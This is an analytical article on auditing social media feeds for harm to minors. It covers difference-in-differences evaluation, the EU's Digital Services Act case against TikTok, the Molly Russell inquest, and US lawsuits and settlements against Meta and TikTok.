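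Auditors can get a more useful answer by testing the behaviour that puts people at risk. Using thirty accounts that linger on dieting videos, they could check whether a platform's limit on recommending such videos works for someone who lingers on them, though they would learn little about the average user.

### What a filter removes by mistake

A filter that reduces harmful content can still leave a vulnerable user worse off if it also removes videos about recovery. Harmful content and recovery content are hard to tell apart because they use similar words and, as the Melbourne team found, many recovery posts contain potentially harmful material.

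Recovery videos were also more common in the Melbourne data, with a monthly average of 139 against 39 that promoted eating disorders, so a small error rate can remove many of them. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the harmful videos but also removes 30% of the recovery videos. It would remove

0.9 × 39 = 35 harmful videos and 0.3 × 139 = 42 recovery videos

An audit that counted only harmful videos would show a 90% improvement, even though the filter had removed more supportive videos than harmful ones. How much this matters depends on which supportive videos were removed, since losing a recovery post full of calorie counts may do no damage. Auditors should therefore have people with clinical knowledge label a sample of both the removed and the remaining videos.

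Testing a classifier on easy videos won't reveal this problem. Li and colleagues took their harmless examples from ordinary watch histories and left out ambiguous videos whose meaning depended on a full transcript. A title and description can misrepresent a video in which someone describes how they stopped starving themselves, so the error rate on such videos may be higher than the published 7.9%.

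User controls can also reduce recommendations of videos about recovery from eating disorders. A person who presses "Not interested" on a video that promotes fasting may want fewer videos about eating disorders or more about recovery, but the button doesn't let them specify which. To test this, an auditor could give clones a history of both harmful and recovery videos, press the button only on the harmful ones, and count how many recovery videos are still recommended.

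### Crediting a change to a measure

An exposure share that falls after a platform introduces a safeguard may have fallen for another reason. The auditor has to subtract the change that would have happened anyway:

effect = (after − before) with the measure − (after − before) without it

This is called a difference-in-differences. Habib and colleagues used it for likes and follows, with control accounts recorded at about the same time. Two results from the YouTube simulation show how misleading a plain before-and-after comparison can be:

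| Accounts | Change with downranking | Change without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful history, homepage | +0.8 points | +2.5 points | −1.7 points |
| Half harmful history, queue beside the video | −3.2 points | −3.1 points | −0.1 points |

The harmful share on the homepage rose despite downranking, but downranking prevented two-thirds of the rise that would otherwise have occurred. An auditor without control accounts would have missed this effect and called the measure a failure. The same auditor would have reported a success in the queue, where the share fell almost as much without any intervention.

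When a platform applies a protective measure to all the users it covers at once, perhaps because a court or regulator has ordered it, no untreated accounts remain in that group. If the measure covers only minors, accounts with adult ages can serve as the comparison. Suppose the share of dieting content in the feed falls from 25% to 15% for accounts aged 13 and from 22% to 17% for accounts aged 25. The effect of the measure is −10 − (−5) = −5 percentage points, half of the apparent improvement. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the measure, which the auditor can check by measuring both several times before the change.

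The calculation combines four averages, each with its own noise, so it needs many accounts. If accounts of the same type vary by 10 points, the standard error with n new accounts in each group is

10 × √(4/n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, the auditor needs about 125 accounts in each of the four groups, or 500 in all. A company could test the measure far more easily with a holdout group, but that would mean withholding a safeguard from children. It could instead introduce the measure region by region, in random order and a few weeks apart, so that every child gets it and the later regions serve as a temporary comparison.

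The counting method must also stay the same. If a newer language model labels the second set of videos and detects more coded references to self-harm, the measured share may rise even though the feed has improved. The auditor should therefore use the newer model to relabel the videos saved from the first audit.

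## How regulators, courts and platforms use audit findings

An audit changes a feed only if someone acts on it. The longest route begins when the auditor publishes the results and the platform replies. A regulator then requests information from the company and issues formal findings, the company changes something, and somebody checks whether the change worked. The European Union's case against TikTok has reached formal findings but not a final decision. Lawsuits in the United States have produced remedies faster, but mostly through settlements, and they have relied mainly on companies' own documents.

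### What the DSA requires of a feed

Three articles of the DSA matter most here:

- Article 28 covers all but the smallest platforms that minors can use. They must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security.
- Article 34 makes very large platforms assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks.
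- Article 35 makes them reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. These can include testing and adapting the recommender.

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can make its case by showing that a company assessed a risk badly or chose safeguards that don't work, without proving that a feed injured a particular child. The evidence about exposure that outside audits provide is therefore more useful in these cases than in a lawsuit over one person's illness.

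Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's risk assessment for 2025. The company acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even if every video follows its rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a wider category that also includes long hours of use and social comparison. It rates that category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

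The main safeguard is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a series of similar videos. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supports the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. This strong objection would apply even if TikTok removed every prohibited video.

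Measures of dispersion can also easily mislead. Suppose a feed of 200 videos contains 60 sad ones in six separate blocks of ten. If the system spaces them out so that no two are adjacent, the longest run falls from ten to one, but the exposure share is still 30%. An assessment should report both the longest run and the exposure share.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, after studying the company's first risk assessment and its answers to requests for information. Amnesty International had published *Driven into the Darkness* three months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the audit prompted the case. According to Slaughter and May, the investigation covers addictive design, rabbit holes and children who misstate their age, among other things.

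| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| October 2025 | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data |
| December 2025 | Binding commitments on advertising transparency |
| 6 February 2026 | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| 24 July 2026 | Preliminary findings on minors' accounts |
| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings on rabbit holes |

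The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the February findings on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also found that users can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. It relied on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies, published research, and interviews with experts. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

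TikTok called the findings of addictive design under the Digital Services Act "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). A Commission spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app. That figure is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't identify which feature causes it.

The July findings concern who can see children's posts. The IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that minors can make their accounts public, and that TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

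The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published in November, concerns the feedback loop between what users watch and what TikTok recommends, which is central to what feed audits test. Officials told Martin that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They didn't need the exact algorithm. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so TikTok can't answer the charge by pointing to how much prohibited material it removes.

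The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how precise the results are. Precision depends more on the number of accounts than on the number of videos. TikTok has the right to examine the investigation file and challenge the evidence.

Officials also found that, among TikTok's own remedies, dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. In the audit with cloned accounts, however, the "not interested" button usually worked better than skipping, although the topic sometimes came back once a clone started watching it again. The two results are compatible if the button works at first and later viewing gradually outweighs it. The published evidence doesn't show how quickly that happens for dieting or sad videos.

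### What it would mean to ignore watch time

According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. The second of these would change the feed most. In the earlier example of three posts, the fasting diary came first with a score of 0.781, and 0.70 of that came from the chance that the user would watch it to the end. These are the scores without that term:

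| Post | Like | Share | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's birthday clip | 0.150 | 0.040 | −0.086 | 0.104 |
| Diary of a five-day fast | 0.025 | 0.400 | −0.344 | 0.081 |
| Football highlights | 0.050 | 0.200 | −0.215 | 0.035 |

The birthday clip now comes first. But if the user's chance of sharing the diary rises from 2% to 3%, the diary's score becomes 0.281 and it returns to the top. Ignoring watch time would help people who linger on videos they would rather not see, but it would do less for someone who likes and shares them.

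A company could also remove watch time from the score but still use past viewing to predict what a user will like or share, so lingering on a video would still shape the feed indirectly. Auditors could test for this from outside more easily than they can test most remedies in this field. They would use pairs of cloned accounts, where one lingers on dieting videos, the other doesn't, and neither presses any button. If TikTok ignores viewing time, the two feeds should differ by no more than the noise level.

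TikTok responded that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, and said that it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can respond before the Commission decides, according to Chan's *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (2026). The Commission must also consult the board of national regulators. If it confirms the breach, it can impose a fine. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) puts the maximum at about €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

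Neither a fine nor a change to the feed is certain, and the DSA sets no deadline for a decision. The German group says the Commission could order interim measures if users face serious harm. It adds that an investigation into rabbit holes on Instagram, open since May 2024, had produced no preliminary findings by early November.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames the slow pace partly on the DSA's design. Regulators start from risk reports that the platforms write themselves, and then have to prove non-compliance without clear standards. She wants binding design rules and would make companies prove that they comply. Dittmer is an Amnesty researcher writing about Amnesty's own audits, but there is evidence to support her case for clear rules. TikTok seems to obey the DSA's ban on profiled adverts for minors, at least for formal adverts,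 and that rule is precise enough to check with six test accounts.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could weaken the provision, since a system that gave watch time 99% of the weight and a child's stated interests 1% might comply.

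### Britain: one girl's data and a code for every child's feed

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The inquest into her death, in September 2022, had records from a real child's accounts, which no test account can provide. In her last six months she had liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The 13% leaves out posts she saw but didn't like, save or share, so it doesn't measure how much of what she saw concerned these subjects.

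The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that algorithms had led to periods of binge viewing of such material, some of which she had not requested. A Meta executive defended many of the posts as safe, while a Pinterest executive apologised and accepted that his site had not been safe when she used it.

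An inquest establishes how one person died and doesn't decide who is legally liable. It can't show how many children had similar feeds, or exactly what would have happened with a different feed. But Walker could consider her records alongside evidence about her life and health, so he could address whether the content harmed her, a question feed audits don't answer. Her family had to wait years for the data. The Online Safety Act 2023 now lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, obtain a dead child's account data from a platform for a coroner.

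The Act also requires platforms to protect children. Under Ofcom's children's codes, which took effect in July 2025, services with risky recommender systems should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also make other harmful material, such as violent content and dangerous challenges, less prominent. Platforms can depart from the codes if they meet the Act's duties another way.

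This is more specific than the DSA's duty to reduce risks, so it is easier to audit. A single self-harm video in a child's feed wouldn't prove a breach, since every filter misses something, but a feed full of them would be hard to defend. The protection also depends on platforms knowing who is a child, so it might not reach children registered as adults, as some in Revealing Reality's study were.

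Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Its early fines, in 2025, were for simpler failings than harmful recommendations. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request for information, and AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. A regulator can establish such failings by visiting a website or recording that a company has not replied. To prove that a recommender fails children, it needs repeated tests with many accounts, or the company's data.

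### The American cases

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 after state investigators posed as children on Facebook and Instagram and documented the sexual messages and material their accounts received. Unlike most feed auditors, the investigators also wanted to see which adults would contact a child. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state accused Meta of deceiving the public about safety, steering minors towards harmful material and people, failing to check ages and building addictive features.

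A US law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so New Mexico based its case on Meta's own statements and design. Meta could respond to a recording of a harmful video in a child's feed by saying that somebody else made the video, so the state also had to show what Meta had built and what it knew.

In the first of the case's two stages, in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the minors who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. Test accounts can't supply that number because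 it depends on what real teenagers would have done.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that states have also applied to lead paint and opioids. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, which brought the total to $942 million.

Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the investigators' accounts influenced the verdict. The judge did give reasons. When he found that Meta's recommendations had connected adults with children, he cited these pieces of evidence:

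- Internal tests in June 2019 showed that people who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts.
- The document on these tests reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
- A Meta employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules.
- Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls.

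For this finding, the judge relied on Meta's tests rather than the state's. A decoy account can prove that a dangerous contact is possible, but the internal documents showed how common such contacts were across the platform and that employees knew about them. The investigators' accounts probably still helped the state bring the case, since it could obtain the documents only after suing.

The evidence of mental harm came from other sources, including clinicians, health surveys and official advisories. For example, the court noted that major depressive episodes among young people in New Mexico more than doubled between 2013/14 and 2022/23. It accepted that genes, family, poverty and other factors shape mental health, but found that problematic social media use is one cause. The trend alone would be weak evidence for this, because many other things changed in the same decade.

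A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). TikTok had settled with her before the trial. In May, all the companies settled the first federal case brought by a school district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) expected the next one, involving Tucson, in January 2027.

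The largest case also ended in a settlement, which Meta reached with 51 attorneys general in August 2026, soon after a federal trial began in Oakland, California. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. Meta denied wrongdoing, and Fortune (2026) reported that the deal still needed a judge's approval. The privacy group EPIC writes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications. It adds that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making their own payments.

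TikTok settled with Alabama the next month for at least $100 million. The changes for teenagers in the state include a two-hour daily limit, no use between midnight and 6 a.m., a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and the option of a feed without personalisation (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Meta accepted similar terms.

Most of these measures restrict how long teenagers use an app rather than what it recommends. The whole audit in *The Looks Trap* would have fit within a single day's two-hour limit, and one of its accounts received harmful videos before the first pause would have occurred. Time limits may still help with sleep and compulsive use. An unpersonalised feed could prevent rabbit holes, but only for teenagers who choose it or whose parents require it. European officials told Martin that the Alabama settlement "does not go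 as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

New Mexico's remedies have the same emphasis. Meta must limit minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and display warnings. The state's list of ordered reforms includes no change to how feeds rank posts. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the measures have no deadline, that their likely effectiveness is unclear, and that Meta plans to appeal.

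Meta's settlement with the 51 attorneys general lets an independent auditor report concerns directly to a committee of the states, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

### What platforms changed, and whether it helped

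Platforms have also changed their feeds without a court order. They rarely say which audit, if any, persuaded them, so the second column of this table shows only what came first:

| Change | What came before | Evidence about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok tests ways to avoid clusters of similar videos (December 2021) | The Wall Street Journal's audit in July 2021 | TikTok has not published its comparison with the users it left out, and later audits still found feeds full of such videos |
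| YouTube limits repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain bodies to US teenagers (November 2023) | Advice from its own expert committee | In a 2024 audit, about a third of the videos recommended to an account posing as a 13-year-old girl promoted eating disorders or were otherwise harmful in this respect |
| Instagram introduces restricted teen accounts (September 2024) | Leaked research, lawsuits and outside tests | In a 2025 test of 47 safety tools, 30 were ineffective or no longer existed |
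| Douyin and Kwai feeds become cleaner (autumn 2025) | A government crackdown | The harmful share fell by more than 75% on two accounts, with no comparison group |

The YouTube result can't show that the limit failed, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which ran the audit, had no comparable account without the limit. The share might have been even higher without it. The result does show that the limit left a large problem for at least one kind of behaviour.

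Béjar, the engineer who testified in New Mexico, led the test of Instagram's tools with academic researchers and campaign groups. Meta said their report misrepresented its tools. Béjar is a prominent critic of the company, but other people can easily check a claim that a particular filter doesn't work. The testers rated some tools ineffective because teenagers could easily get round them, which is a reasonable standard for a child safety feature but stricter than asking whether it ever works.

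The clearest successes are narrower. Rules worked in Youth Mode on Douyin and Kwai and for TikTok's formal adverts to minors, but the problem continued where they didn't apply, in the ordinary feeds of Douyin and Kwai and in hidden advertising on TikTok.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Critics argue that the recent measures are too blunt. The settlements require stronger age checks, which means collecting information about adults too. Lawfare warns that this threatens everyone's ability to use the internet anonymously. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists another objection, that some of the changes would violate the right to free speech if a law imposed them. An alarming audit of six accounts can add to the pressure for such measures, but it does not assess their drawbacks.

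The criticism is strongest against bans on social media for teenagers, which most EU governments now favour, according to Dittmer. She sees them as a quick fix that regulates children instead of companies. The audits partly support her, because they found a fault in how feeds respond to a user's behaviour, and a ban would leave that fault in place for everyone above the age limit. Children who got round the ban by claiming to be adults would also lose the protections platforms give teen accounts. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined teenagers to find ways around Meta's new limits too. A ban might still help by reducing overall use, but feed audits can't show whether it would.

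It is less clear that small audits caused these measures, since the American cases depended mainly on internal documents and the Commission ran its own tests. Waiting for complete evidence also delays protection. A girl who was 13 when the Commission opened its case against TikTok was nearly 16 when it issued its findings on rabbit holes. The companies hold the most informative data, such as TikTok's comparison with its holdout group, and have little reason to publish results that could be used against them.

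A measure should require more evidence if it would do more harm should the audit prove wrong. One saved video and the account's settings are enough for a regulator to demand an explanation from the company. Several independent audits with the same result justify making feeds respond less to watch time on accounts registered to children. If this is a mistake, the company can reverse it, and the children will have had a less engaging feed for a few months. Excluding all teenagers from a platform would take away friends, information and support as well as harmful videos, so it requires evidence of how the platform helps and harms teenagers in general, which no feed audit provides.

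Regulators can also collect better evidence while they act. TikTok's settlement with Alabama applies only to teenagers in that state, so auditors could run identical accounts there and in a neighbouring state, before and after the changes. They could test whether the unpersonalised feed ignores what an account watches, and whether the ordinary feed has changed. They would need to start soon, because the comparison will no longer work if the neighbouring state reaches a similar settlement.
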